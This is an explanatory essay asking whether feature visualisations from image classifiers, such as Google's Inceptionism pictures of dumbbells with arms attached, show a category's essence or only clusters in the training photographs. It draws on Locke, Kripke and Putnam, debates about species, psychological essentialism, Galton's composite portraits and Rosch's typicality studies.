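# Do pictures of what a neural network has learned show the essence of a category or only clusters in its training data?

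## What is the dispute about?

A neural network trained to sort photographs into categories also holds enough information to produce pictures of those categories. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) showed how to produce such pictures in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They wrote that engineers train a network by showing it many examples, in the hope that it will "extract the essence of the matter at hand". For example, a network should learn that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, and should learn to ignore shape, size, colour and orientation, which vary. They suggested using the pictures to check whether the network had learned this.

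Their four pictures of dumbbells turned out less well. The dumbbells are recognisable, but they have muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and suggested that its training images might never have shown one without an arm holding it. They called this a training mishap of the kind that such pictures help engineers correct.

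Press accounts dropped the "completely" that qualified the verdict and the "maybe" that qualified the explanation. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* stated as fact that arms were common in pictures of dumbbells, and added that the computer could not come up with a "perfect Platonic form" of an object. Birkett (2015), in *What the dog-fish and camel-bird can tell us*, went further, arguing that a network works on correlation and probability and so cannot tell what merely happens to accompany a thing from what the thing must have. She compared it to someone who believes that cherries occur only on top of ice-cream sundaes. Neither article gives a count of arms in the training photographs, and four pictures of one category from one network are weak evidence for a claim about what all such networks lack.

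### What a classifier computes

The network was a classifier, a network trained to assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes, including "dumbbell". Each pixel enters the network as values for red, green and blue (Miller, in *DeepDream*). These numbers pass through a stack of layers, ten to thirty in the networks that Mordvintsev and colleagues described, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

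The network's inner layers encode an image as a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of that image. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) defines a representation, in the engineering sense, as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. An encoding can meet that definition without being *about* dumbbells in the way a person's thought is about them.

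The last layer yields one number per class, the class score (also called the logit), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With n classes and a class score sₖ for class k, the probability of k is

p(k) = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

If a classifier with only three classes gives an image a score of 4 for dumbbell, 2 for barbell and 1 for hammer, the probability of dumbbell is about 84%. If the other two scores each fall by 2, that probability rises to about 98%, even though the dumbbell score is unchanged. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, therefore treats the scores as the evidence for each class and warns that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. A picture that maximises the probability of "dumbbell" might mostly show the absence of barbells and hammers.

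Training sets the millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what the layers compute. The training data are photographs that people have labelled. A training procedure goes through them repeatedly, each time shifting the parameters slightly so that the labelled class scores higher. Šekrst and Skansi (2022), in *Machine learning and essentialism*, compare the trained network to a student who has practised on worked problems and then meets new ones in an exam. Each label applies to the whole photograph and does not mark which pixels belong to the object. If most photographs labelled "dumbbell" include an arm, then responding to the arm raises the "dumbbell" score, just as responding to the iron discs does. An arm learned in this way is a context feature, meaning something that often appears with members of a category but is not part of them.

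Feature visualisation changes an image in small steps, keeping the network's trained parameters fixed, until a chosen unit, direction or class score becomes very high. The result is a class visualisation if the score is for a class such as "dumbbell". Researchers still make such pictures and read them much as Google's engineers did. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing what happens inside image networks, applies feature visualisation to features that a second network extracts from the image network, and describes the procedure as "revealing the visual pattern it has learned to detect".

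### Is the arm an error?

The essence of a thing is what makes it a member of its kind, and without it, the thing would not be a member. On the first view of the dumbbell pictures, there is a fact about what makes something a dumbbell, and a good network learns to respond to it. A dumbbell on the rack of an empty gym is still a dumbbell, so the arm in the picture is not part of the essence, and the network has made an error. A classifier that relies on arms may miss the dumbbell on the rack or mistake an arm gripping something else for a dumbbell.

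People who hold this view disagree about how fundamental the fault is. Mordvintsev and colleagues saw it as a mishap in one network's training. Birkett thought that simulating intelligence requires some organising component in addition to feature detection. The Gradient's *How Aristotle is Fixing Deep Learning's Flaws* offers Aristotle's account of essence as a model for how networks should learn. Aristotle equated a thing's essence with its definition, which names the wider class the thing belongs to and then what distinguishes it within that class.

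The opposing view is that a category is just a name for a group of properties that tend to occur together, so there is nothing behind the co-occurrences for a network to find. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes a robin as a single point in a space whose dimensions cover everything one could know about it, and robins as a group of neighbouring points. A cluster concept is one whose members share enough of a set of properties, none of which is required of all. *Clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), a philosopher's blog post that is critical of cluster accounts, observes that people commonly compare such a concept to a network in which every property has a weight. On this view, the arm is one more weighted property. If arms accompany dumbbells in the photographs, training should give the arm a high weight, and an engineer who "corrects" this by adding photographs of racks is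 replacing one set of co-occurrences with another.

Šekrst and Skansi cite and endorse a moderate version of this from the pattern-recognition researcher Duin, who holds that most applications of pattern recognition have no known, small set of essential features. His claim is about what is known, so it is compatible with an essence that nobody has managed to write down. A bachelor's thesis, *Using the idea of neural networks to argue against essentialism*, argues more boldly that concepts, understood by analogy with neural networks, cannot have the properties that philosophers ascribe to essences, and that essences are therefore a redundant assumption. The thesis carries little authority, but few texts state the position so bluntly.

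Retraining the network would not settle the dispute, because both sides can expect the arm to fade if the training data include enough dumbbells without arms. They disagree about whether the arm was *wrong* before, and calling it wrong requires a standard that the old photographs did not supply. Landau and Keren discuss the general form of this difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose that some inner state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, with no mistakes. We cannot tell which from correlation alone. Similarly, a score that is high for dumbbells in use may be a poor representation of dumbbells or a good representation of dumbbells being lifted.

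A person can also believe in essences without calling the arm an error. A contributor to *Computers on Acid*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, argued that the network had extracted the essence of a dumbbell, because a dumbbell is a weight for an arm to lift and the picture shows its function along with its form. That is a reasonable suggestion about tools. The arm is a mistake only under some theory of what the essence of a dumbbell would be, and Mordvintsev and colleagues did not give one.

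### What such a picture could show

A class visualisation of a dumbbell with an arm could show any of five things, or a mixture of them. Both sides have so far assumed that it shows what the network learned about dumbbells as such.

- The essence of the kind. A picture is an awkward carrier for this, because it has to give its object some colour, size and angle, and Mordvintsev and colleagues listed these among the things that do not matter in a fork. The viewer must already know which parts of the picture to disregard.

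- A cluster of properties in the world. People do lift dumbbells, so arms and dumbbells occur together whether or not anyone is there with a camera.

- A regularity of the training photographs. Dumbbells may spend most of their time on racks while photographers prefer them in use. The arm would then be common in the data and much rarer in the gym.

- What separates this class from the classifier's other classes. If nothing else on the list comes with a forearm gripping a short bar, the forearm is good evidence for "dumbbell" even if few dumbbells have one nearby. The reverse also holds. In the Hacker News thread that neurologic (2015) opened on the Google post, one commenter pointed out that a network trained only to discriminate will ignore structure it does not need for that purpose, such as the exact number and position of an animal's body parts.

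- A product of the method that made the picture. Starting from random noise and simply raising the score does not work very well, as Mordvintsev and colleagues admitted. They had to add an image prior, a constraint that pushes the image towards the look of natural photographs, for instance by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

The image prior is an unlikely source of the arm if it was as simple as their example. A rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about arms, though it can affect texture and colour. *Feature Visualization* cautions that when the prior is itself a model learned from real images, the pictures look most like photographs, but it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what from the prior. The worry persists in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which objects that constraints designed by hand may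 introduce external biases.

One experiment gives direct evidence that the make-up of the training photographs matters. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) examines why some class visualisations show a canonical view of the object, such as a table lamp with its shade and base, while others do not. The researchers chose five classes without canonical visualisations from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by hand: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. Canonical photographs made up between 2% (school bus) and 18% (cup) of each class. The researchers moved these photographs into five new classes, one for each original, used altered copies to bring every class up to about 1,300 images, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The visualisations of the new classes were canonical.

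School buses are the same kind of thing in either class, so the photographs can explain the difference, but the essence of a school bus and the cluster of properties that school buses have in the world cannot. However, the new network, unlike the old one, was also trained to tell canonical school buses from all other school buses, and that contrast may be partly responsible for the canonical look. So even an experiment designed to test the influence of the photographs does not separate two of the five possibilities.

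The other pictures in the Google post are a cruder sign of the same influence. In these, the procedure amplified whatever a layer responded to in a photograph of clouds. Animals appeared, and Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed this to the network having been trained mostly on images of animals. The pictures that users then made with Google's tool were full of dog faces, which the digital-art organisation Rhizome traced to the 2012 ImageNet competition, which included a bonus task on 120 sub-classes of dog.

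### Whether there are only two options

The choice between essence and clusters may leave out other possibilities. Otsuka (2026), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts accounts of concepts into four families, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance. Similarity accounts are close to the cluster view and abstraction accounts somewhat resemble the essence view, but accounts based on function or invariance do not clearly fit either. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, questions the common belief that networks must develop abstract human concepts to perform complex tasks, and the further belief that they store these concepts in individual units. If a network sorts dumbbells by a concept that no person has, a picture of that concept need not match a definition or a familiar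 cluster. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, instead distinguishes networks that uncover the true factors behind their data from networks that build useful features. Of five papers that Culcu classified, three treated representations as constructions and none as discoveries of structure in nature, but five papers classified by one person are too few to characterise a field.

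The old vocabulary is now also applied to much larger models. Landau and Keren examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow, their representations become more alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. In a 2026 reply that they call Aristotelian, Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance resemblances and found that much of the similarity disappeared, leaving a more modest, local kind. Landau and Keren's own objection applies to whatever similarity remains. They argue that even if two networks organise their inputs in the same way, this does not settle what either network represents.

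Šekrst and Skansi argue instead that in supervised learning, the categories, and anything that looks like an essence, come from the labels, which people wrote. On their account, we can't tell whether dumbbells or dogs have essences by looking for essence-like features in a trained system.

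## What would the essence of a dumbbell or a dog be?

Anyone who calls the arm an error is claiming that a dumbbell could lack an arm and still be a dumbbell. Philosophers put such claims in terms of essential and accidental properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* separates two senses of those words. In the modal sense, an essential property is one that a thing could not have lacked, and an accidental property is one that it has but could have lacked. Many people would say that a dog named Emma could not have existed without being a dog, though she could have had a different owner. More exactly, P is modally essential to an object o if and only if

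o has P, and necessarily, if o exists, then o has P.

The words "if o exists" are there because Emma might never have existed, in which case she would not have been a dog or anything else.

In the other, older sense, which Socrates and Aristotle used, a property is essential if it helps to answer the question "What is it?" The two senses often pick out the same properties, but Kit Fine argued in 1994 that they don't always. Socrates could not have existed without being distinct from the Eiffel Tower, yet nobody would mention the tower to explain what Socrates is. Fine also considers the set whose only member is Socrates. We have to mention Socrates to explain what that set is, but we can explain what he is without mentioning the set. This asymmetry is useful for thinking about tools.

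The dispute over the pictures is about the essence of a *kind*, which differs from the essence of an individual. A property is essential to a kind if, necessarily, everything that belongs to the kind has it. Being unmarried is essential to bachelors in this sense, but it does not follow that Michael, a bachelor, could not have married. Likewise, there may be a property that every dumbbell must have, even though the iron in a particular dumbbell could have been made into an anchor instead.

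### Locke's two essences

John Locke distinguished two kinds of essence in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). In the chapter *Of the Names of Substances*, the *real essence* of gold is the constitution of its imperceptibly small parts, which causes its colour, its weight and everything else we can observe about it. The *nominal essence* is the idea people attach to the word "gold", such as that of a heavy yellow body that can be hammered and melted. The medieval scholastics had used a single "substantial form" both to explain an object's properties and to determine its species. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains, Locke used the real essence to explain an object's properties and the nominal essence to sort it into a species.

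Locke's main reason was that nobody in 1689 knew the real essence of gold or of a sheep, so nobody could be using it to sort things. He compared us to a countryman looking at the famous clock in Strasbourg, who sees the hand move and hears the hour strike but knows nothing of the wheels inside. People's nominal essences also differ. For children, a shining yellow colour is enough to make something gold, while adults add weight or malleability. A metal that was like gold in every other way but shattered under the hammer would be gold for people who had left malleability out of their idea of gold, but not for people who had included it. On this view, nature makes things alike, and people decide where to draw the boundaries between sorts.

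Scholars still disagree about whether Locke believed in natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect the structure of the world. Some recent scholars read him as believing that members of a species share a real essence, while *Locke and Natural Kinds* (Nauta, 2025) defends the more radical reading that he cannot be a realist about natural kinds.

Much like the countryman, a classifier trained on photographs has only the outsides of things to go on, and it sorts them under names that people supplied. A class visualisation can therefore be compared to a picture of the network's nominal essence for "dumbbell", with the arm playing the role that shining yellow plays in a child's idea of gold. The comparison is imperfect, since Locke's nominal essence is a list of requirements and a classifier adds up evidence. But it helps with a question left over from the opening dispute, which is what standard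 could make the arm *wrong* if the training photographs did not supply one.

Locke imagined Adam coining two new words. Adam could not be mistaken about what they stood for, because he had made up the ideas himself. His descendants, who found the words already in use, had to match their ideas to other people's and could fail. A classifier is in the descendants' position, because people had settled what "dumbbell" applies to before anyone collected the photographs. They apply it to dumbbells on racks, so a network that needs to see an arm to recognize a dumbbell does not match their usage. We can say this without deciding whether dumbbells have a real essence.

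### Why looks do not settle membership

Chemists have since discovered gold's hidden constitution, which Locke thought nobody could know. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that once we know such a constitution, we treat it as what the word referred to all along, rather than as one more item to add to the nominal essence.

In his January 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke asked whether we could discover that gold is not yellow. Suppose the air around gold mines had always caused an optical illusion, and the metal was really blue. The newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. So being yellow is not necessary for being gold. Looking like gold is not sufficient either, because iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold but is a different substance. Gold is essentially the element with atomic number 79, a fact we had to discover empirically. Kripke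 concluded that we can discover essences by investigation, and that what we discover may still be a necessary truth.

Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, made the same case for living things. A three-legged tiger is still a tiger, and a lemon that never turns yellow is still a lemon. If the stripes on tigers turned out to be paint, we would go on calling the animals tigers, and we would be right. Putnam thought that when we call something a lemon, we suggest that some "essential nature" explains both its peel and its taste. He took this nature to be chromosome structure, and believed that finding it was a job for science rather than the analysis of language. He thought other words, such as "bachelor", have ordinary definitions, and guessed that there are perhaps three hundred of them.

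In his best-known example, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose seas and rain consist of a liquid that looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures and pressures but has a different, long chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first call it water, then correct themselves after analysing it.

A photograph of a lake of XYZ could match a photograph of a lake of water pixel for pixel. A classifier computes its class scores from the pixels alone, so it would give both photographs the same scores, however well it had been trained. If Kripke and Putnam are right about water, then what makes something water does not affect these scores and cannot appear in a picture made by raising them. The classifier may still be very accurate, because Earth has no lakes of XYZ and looking like water is an excellent sign of being water here.

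W. V. Quine doubted that there are facts of this sort to discover, because he thought a thing has essential properties only relative to how we describe it. If we describe a man as a mathematician, it seems essential that he is rational but not that he has two legs. If we describe the same man as a cyclist, the reverse seems true. The usual reply is that some questions about a thing make sense however we refer to it. For example, the number of Martian moons is two, and we can ask whether *that number* could have failed to be greater than one. It could not, although Mars could have had fewer moons. This reply works well for numbers, but it is less clear that it works for dogs.

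### Dogs

Gold has a hidden structure that makes it gold, but most philosophers of biology doubt that all dogs share a structure that makes them dogs. David Hull argued in the 1960s that evolution is incompatible with defining a species by traits that all its members must have and nothing else can have. Species vary and change gradually, and a puppy born without some gene or physical trait that every earlier dog had would still be a dog.

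An essentialist can answer that the odd puppy is a normal dog gone wrong. The scholastics had a version of this answer to Locke, who thought that "monsters" and other borderline births counted against fixed species. They held that every member of a species has the same form, but that the matter is sometimes unsuitable. Elliott Sober objected in 1980 that this answer assumes each species has a natural state and that variation comes from interference with it. But the same genes produce a larger animal on one diet and a smaller one on another, and nothing in genetics makes either size the natural one. Nor does anything in genetics make one set of genes, such as a Great Dane's, the proper set and others, such as a chihuahua's, deviations from it.

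The alternative is that the essence is historical. Paul Griffiths proposed in 1999 that species and larger biological groups have essences, which consist in descent. An animal is a dog because of its place in the tree of life. Locke wanted to know why a shock (a shaggy lapdog) and a hound are not as distinct as a spaniel and an elephant. On this view, the reason is that the lapdog and the hound have a recent common ancestor, while the spaniel and the elephant do not. It also follows that a creature on Twin Earth could match Emma molecule for molecule and not be a dog. A real case of resemblance without close kinship is the thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial that had a head and body strikingly like a dog's but was more closely related to kangaroos than to dogs.

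Michael Devitt defended intrinsic essences in 2008. Indian rhinos have one horn and African rhinos have two, and a biologist who says that an animal has one horn because it is an Indian rhino seems to have explained something. Devitt argued that ancestry alone cannot explain this, because something inside the animal has to make the horn grow. He concluded that the essence of a species is at least partly an intrinsic, largely genetic property. This seems to me the weak step in an otherwise reasonable argument. His opponents can agree that something inside each rhino makes its horn grow and reply that what explains an animal's traits might not be what makes it a member of its species, as Locke thought.

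A class visualisation cannot show the essence of a dog, whether that essence is its genes or its ancestry, because genes are too small to photograph and ancestry is not in the animal. The visualisation can show ears, a muzzle and fur. These are good signs that an animal is a dog, but on either theory they are not what makes it one.

### Dumbbells

Locke expected the essence of an artefact to be easier to know than that of a natural thing. A craftsman designs a watch and so knows the idea behind it, which mostly concerns its shape and sometimes its motion. On that view, the essence of a dumbbell would be something like a short bar with a weight at each end, and a picture could come close to showing it.

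Shape is a poor criterion for what makes something a dumbbell. A hollow plastic dumbbell made for a film has the right shape but is useless for exercise, while two tins of cement on a broomstick make a crude but genuine dumbbell. Function may be a better criterion, since a dumbbell is for loading the lifter's muscles, but it has problems too. A kettlebell has nearly the same function, and a dumbbell used as a doorstop for twenty years is still a dumbbell.

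The doorstop example suggests looking at what the maker intended. The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that we count something as a chair if it looks as though someone intended to make the same kind of thing as existing chairs and succeeded. The philosopher Amie Thomasson holds a related view about what artefacts are, not just how we classify them. On her account, the maker must have a largely correct idea of the kind and largely succeed in carrying it out, so makers of dumbbells could not all be badly wrong about what dumbbells are, the way everyone was once wrong about gold. Putnam disagreed, and thought that even the word "pencil" works like "water". If the pencil-like objects on Twin Earth turned out to be organisms, we would have discovered that Twin Earth has no pencils.

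A maker's intention, like ancestry, is a fact about a thing's origin. If Bloom and Thomasson are right, two objects could look exactly alike but only one would be a dumbbell, because someone made the other to be a sculpture.

The contributor to *Computers on Acid* who defended the arm was relying on function. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. What a tool is depends on what it is for.

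2. A dumbbell is for an arm to lift.

3. A picture of two heavy discs and a rod leaves the lifting out, and a picture that includes a muscular arm puts it in.

4. So the picture with the arm captures more of the essence of a dumbbell.

Steps 1 and 2 are plausible, at least if function counts toward essence. But no arm is holding a dumbbell on the rack, so *being held by an arm* is accidental in the modal sense. The defender can reply that the essential property is being *for* arms, which the dumbbell on the rack still has. Fine's example of the set shows that this reply is coherent. We may need to mention arms to explain what a dumbbell is, just as we need to mention Socrates to explain what the set is. This can be so even though an arm is no part of a dumbbell and we can explain what an arm is without mentioning dumbbells.

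But the reply gives up step 3. A picture of an arm gripping a dumbbell shows the dumbbell being held, but not what it is for. Someone carrying dumbbells out of a flat on moving day would look much the same. Viewers who know about gyms supply the purpose themselves. If the picture had shown a dumbbell in front of a mirror, presumably nobody would have argued that the mirror was essential, though mirrors are common in gyms. We treat the arm differently because we already know what dumbbells are for.

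Visualisations of other tools can also help test whether the network learned function. If classifiers generally learn what tools are for, their visualisations of hammers and screwdrivers should tend to include hands. Arms on dumbbells alone are just as easy to explain by the fact that dumbbells often appear with arms in photographs.

### Does an essence have a look?

Purpose and ancestry are hard to draw. A triangle should be easier, because its essence is just its shape, and Locke held that in mathematics the real and nominal essences are the same. But he also saw a difficulty with the general idea of a triangle, which must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once".

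In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, Berkeley quoted this passage and invited his readers to check whether they could form any such idea. He was confident they could not. Any triangle we draw or imagine has particular angles and side lengths. Locke may have meant something more like a description than a mental image, in which case the objection doesn't apply to his view. It still applies to actual pictures, since even a blurred average of a thousand triangles is one particular grey smudge.

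Berkeley accepted that a particular figure can stand for all others of its kind. The generality comes from how we use the figure. A geometer who wants to show how to bisect a line draws one black line an inch long, and the result holds for every line. Someone can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles while looking at a diagram of a right-angled isosceles triangle. The proof is general because no step in it relies on the right angle or the equal sides. Berkeley later added a passage allowing that we can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its other features.

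A class visualisation is a particular image too, and nothing in it marks the arm as more or less important than the colour. In geometry, we can check the proof to see which features of the diagram it used. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be to cover up the arm and see whether the "dumbbell" score falls. That is worth doing, but it would show us what the score depends on, not what being a dumbbell depends on.

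So a picture alone cannot reveal an essence, even if there is one and the network has responded to it. The picture shows which visible properties raise the score, but not which of them, if any, are essential. To judge that, a viewer must already have an account of the kind to compare with the picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues made this comparison for the fork.

### People believe in essences anyway

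People readily see essences in things. Psychologists who study this habit call it *psychological essentialism*, the belief that members of a category share a hidden and lasting nature that causes the properties we can see. The belief can be widespread whether or not essences exist.

In experiments published in 1991, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told young children about baby animals that grow up among another species. In one story, a calf goes to live with pigs and never sees another cow. They asked the children whether it would moo or oink, and whether its tail would be straight or curly. Four-year-olds mostly said that it would moo and have a straight tail. They expected these traits to depend on the calf's nature rather than its surroundings, although they could not have observed mooing in the newborn calf.

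In work published in 1989, Frank Keil told children stories about things that had been altered. In one story, doctors dye a raccoon black, give it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looks and smells like a skunk. Kindergarten children tended to say that it was now a skunk, while children of nine or ten tended to say that it was still a raccoon, which is the answer Putnam would give. But when Keil told them about a coffeepot that had been rebuilt as a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it had become one.

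These results do not show that children have a detailed theory of essences. A child might say that the calf will moo simply because cows moo, or because its mother did, without supposing that something inside the calf is responsible. But children do seem to treat some traits as inherited when they are not. Some young children predict that a baby born to Chinese parents and brought up by German speakers will grow up speaking Chinese.

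If adults keep some of this habit, they would feel that a picture shows or fails to show what a dog *really* is, regardless of what the network had learned. Keil's coffeepot suggests that this feeling should be weaker for dumbbells than for dogs, so it is a little odd that a dumbbell became the standard example of an essence that a network failed to find.

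## What is a cluster concept, and where are the clusters?

People who doubt that dogs or dumbbells have essences still have to explain how we use the words so reliably. They usually answer that the words express cluster concepts. A thing falls under a cluster concept if it has enough of a set of properties, though it doesn't need any particular one.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known version of this answer in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games have in common, and told his readers to look rather than assume that they must share something. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different sorts, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. He found only overlapping similarities, and called them *family resemblances*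 because build, eye colour and gait overlap among relatives in the same way.

The philosopher Renford Bambrough gave a schematic example of this structure in 1961. If each of five objects has all but one of five properties, and each lacks a different one, then any two of the objects share three properties, but no property belongs to all five.

Resemblance is too easy to find to define a category by itself, however. A dumbbell and a dog both weigh more than a feather and less than a bus, so we need to say which similarities count. *Family resemblances and criteria* points out another problem, which is that the usual reading of Wittgenstein reverses cause and effect. The Churchills look alike because they belong to one family, not the other way round, and a son who looks nothing like his father is still his son. Taken literally, then, the metaphor supports defining categories by descent rather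 than resemblance, as Griffiths's historical account of species does. Wittgenstein probably did not intend a theory of what makes something a game, and later writers had to supply one.

### Galton's average faces

Francis Galton tried to photograph a type by combining portraits, a method he described to the Anthropological Institute in the late 1870s in *Composite Portraits*. He pricked two holes in each portrait so that he could hang them all on a pair of pins with the eyes lined up. If one portrait needed an exposure of eighty seconds, he exposed the same photographic plate to each of eight portraits for ten seconds. Features that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, while individual peculiarities left little trace. The width of the blur around an outline measured how far the faces departed from their average.

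Galton said he began with men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery because the Director-General of Prisons had given him a large collection of their photographs, all of about the same size and in much the same pose. The composites were better looking than the men. Galton wrote that the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared, and concluded that the pictures showed "the man who is liable to fall into crime". A simpler conclusion would have been that violent criminals have no facial features in common beyond those they share with everyone else.

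Galton called the process "pictorial statistics" in *Composite Portraiture*. Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* quotes an 1879 lecture in which Galton said that no statistician would group objects that "do not cluster towards a common centre", and that a composite of such a group would be monstrous. But his own results suggest that this safeguard is weak for faces. He reported that almost any two faces of similar proportions combine easily, and that nobody glancing at a composite would doubt that it showed a living person. So a convincing composite does not show that the people in it form a type. Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* describes how the pictures did harm by making social groups such as criminals look like biological ones.

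Galton also learned that the person who draws an average can change it. He had an engraver copy a composite portrait of three men for printing, and the engraver made it look exactly like one of them, though he had never seen that man's portrait.

Galton thought that composite photographs resembled what philosophers call abstract ideas, and suggested "cumulative" ideas as a better name. Berkeley would have objected that a blurred triangle is still one particular picture. Wittgenstein was more sympathetic. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Conference briefing the Wittgenstein archive* finds a first hint of family resemblance in his *Lecture on Ethics*, where he offered several near-synonyms for "ethics" and compared their effect to that of Galton's plates. He also made his own composite and carried it in an album. According to *Family Resemblance, Composite Photography, and Unity of Concept* (2005),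 people at first took it for an ordinary photograph of a woman. According to a University of Cambridge account, Galton wanted a single most probable face, while Wittgenstein valued the blur because it kept many possibilities in view.

### Typical birds

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested whether people treat all members of a category as equals. In one study, about two hundred American students rated several dozen items from 1 to 7 on how good an example of its category each one was. The students largely agreed, ranking robins and sparrows near the top for birds and ostriches and penguins near the bottom. Rosch had also timed people as they judged whether sentences such as "A robin is a bird" were true, and they answered faster for typical members than for atypical ones.

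In 1975, Rosch and Carolyn Mervis investigated what makes a member typical of its category. They chose six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, with twenty members each, and had 400 students list the members' attributes. They weighted each attribute by how many of the category's twenty members had it, and scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. These scores correlated closely with ratings of typicality (0.84 to 0.94). The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Hardly any attribute applied to all twenty members of a category, much as Wittgenstein had said of games.

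This is weaker evidence against essences than it seems. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman ran similar tests on categories that have strict definitions. Their participants rated 3 a better odd number than 447, although they also said that a number is either odd or not. So people can find some members of a category more typical than others even when the category has an essence and they know what it is. We therefore cannot conclude from a network's picture of a very typical dog whether dogs have an essence.

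Psychologists have two main theories of what people store when they learn a category. According to prototype theories, they store a summary, such as the average member, and compare new objects with it. According to exemplar theories, they store the individual examples and judge a new object by its total similarity to all of them. The theories often make the same predictions, but Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer (1978) found a case where they differ. Participants learned to sort figures that varied in four two-valued properties, which we can write as strings of 1s and 0s:

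- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111

- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Every property is usually 1 in category A, so the category's prototype is 1111. The figure 1110 is closer to that prototype than 1010 is, so it should be easier to learn if people store prototypes. If people store examples, 1010 should be easier, because it differs in just one property from two other members of A and from no member of B, while 1110 differs in just one property from one other member of A and from two members of B. The participants found 1010 easier. Psychologists still disagree about how far this result generalises beyond small artificial categories.

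A single picture could represent a concept stored as a prototype, but not one stored as a memory of many separate examples.

### What holds a cluster together

Typicality ratings measure people's judgments, and people could in principle find typical members in a category that corresponds to nothing in the world. The encyclopedia OECS gives the example of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. We can infer almost nothing else about an object from knowing that it is round and green, whereas we can infer a great deal from knowing that it is a dog.

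The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to explain this difference without requiring an essence that every member shares. In a definition that Slater (2015) quotes in *Natural Kindness*, a *homeostatic property cluster* is a group of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that cause this. "Homeostatic" is a term from biology for processes that keep something steady, such as body temperature. For species, Boyd's mechanisms include interbreeding, shared selection pressures and limits on how embryos can develop. These keep most dogs alike in most respects, while allowing for a dog with three legs. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, quotes an earlier and broader formulation in which some of the properties may themselves make others more likely, without a separate mechanism.

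We want natural kinds to let us safely infer some properties from others, and Slater argues that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They aren't necessary because every up quark has the same charge and spin, and as far as anyone knows, no mechanism keeps these properties together. They aren't sufficient because mechanisms can fail. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep the temperature steady if its wiring is bad. We could add a robot that switches the thermostat back on, but then we would have to ask what keeps the robot working.

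Slater's revision keeps the cluster but replaces the mechanism with *stability*. He compares the properties in a stable cluster to a clique of five friends. If we see three of them at a shopping centre, the other two are probably there too, however long they stay. Likewise, a kind is useful if things with some of its properties reliably have the rest. How reliable this must be depends on the science. Natural selection may be slowly breaking up a species' cluster of properties, but a vet can still use some of those properties to infer others today.

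Another objection, from Carl Craver, is that people's interests partly decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. De Canson accepts this but argues that it does little harm. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the damage to the insulation around nerve fibres, and in another it doesn't. Whether these count as one disease or two depends on how much detail our description of the mechanism includes, and doctors classify them both ways. But no level of detail gives multiple sclerosis and heart disease a shared mechanism that every other condition lacks. I think this is a good answer for diseases. It implies that several ways of dividing things up can be correct, though most are wrong.

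Boyd's account does not easily exclude the arm from the dumbbell cluster. Arms and dumbbells occur together for a causal reason, because people make dumbbells to lift them. Photographers' preferences are also a mechanism of a kind, and they may bring arms and dumbbells together more often than lifting does. Slater's test is more helpful. Two discs on a short bar are a good sign, wherever we find them, that an object is heavy and made to be gripped. But their reliability as a sign that an arm is present depends heavily on whether we are looking at a rack or a fitness magazine.

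### Points in a space

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, an essay by the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats robins as neighbouring points in a space of properties. Robins differ in mass and volume, but heavier robins also tend to be larger, so their points lie roughly along a line. If we place birds so that distance matches how different they look to people, robins, sparrows and pigeons form neighbouring clumps near the centre, with penguins and ostriches further out. Yudkowsky pictures the category "bird" as a glow over this space, brightest at the centre and dim at the ostriches. He thinks the clumps existed before the category, which people formed by observing them.

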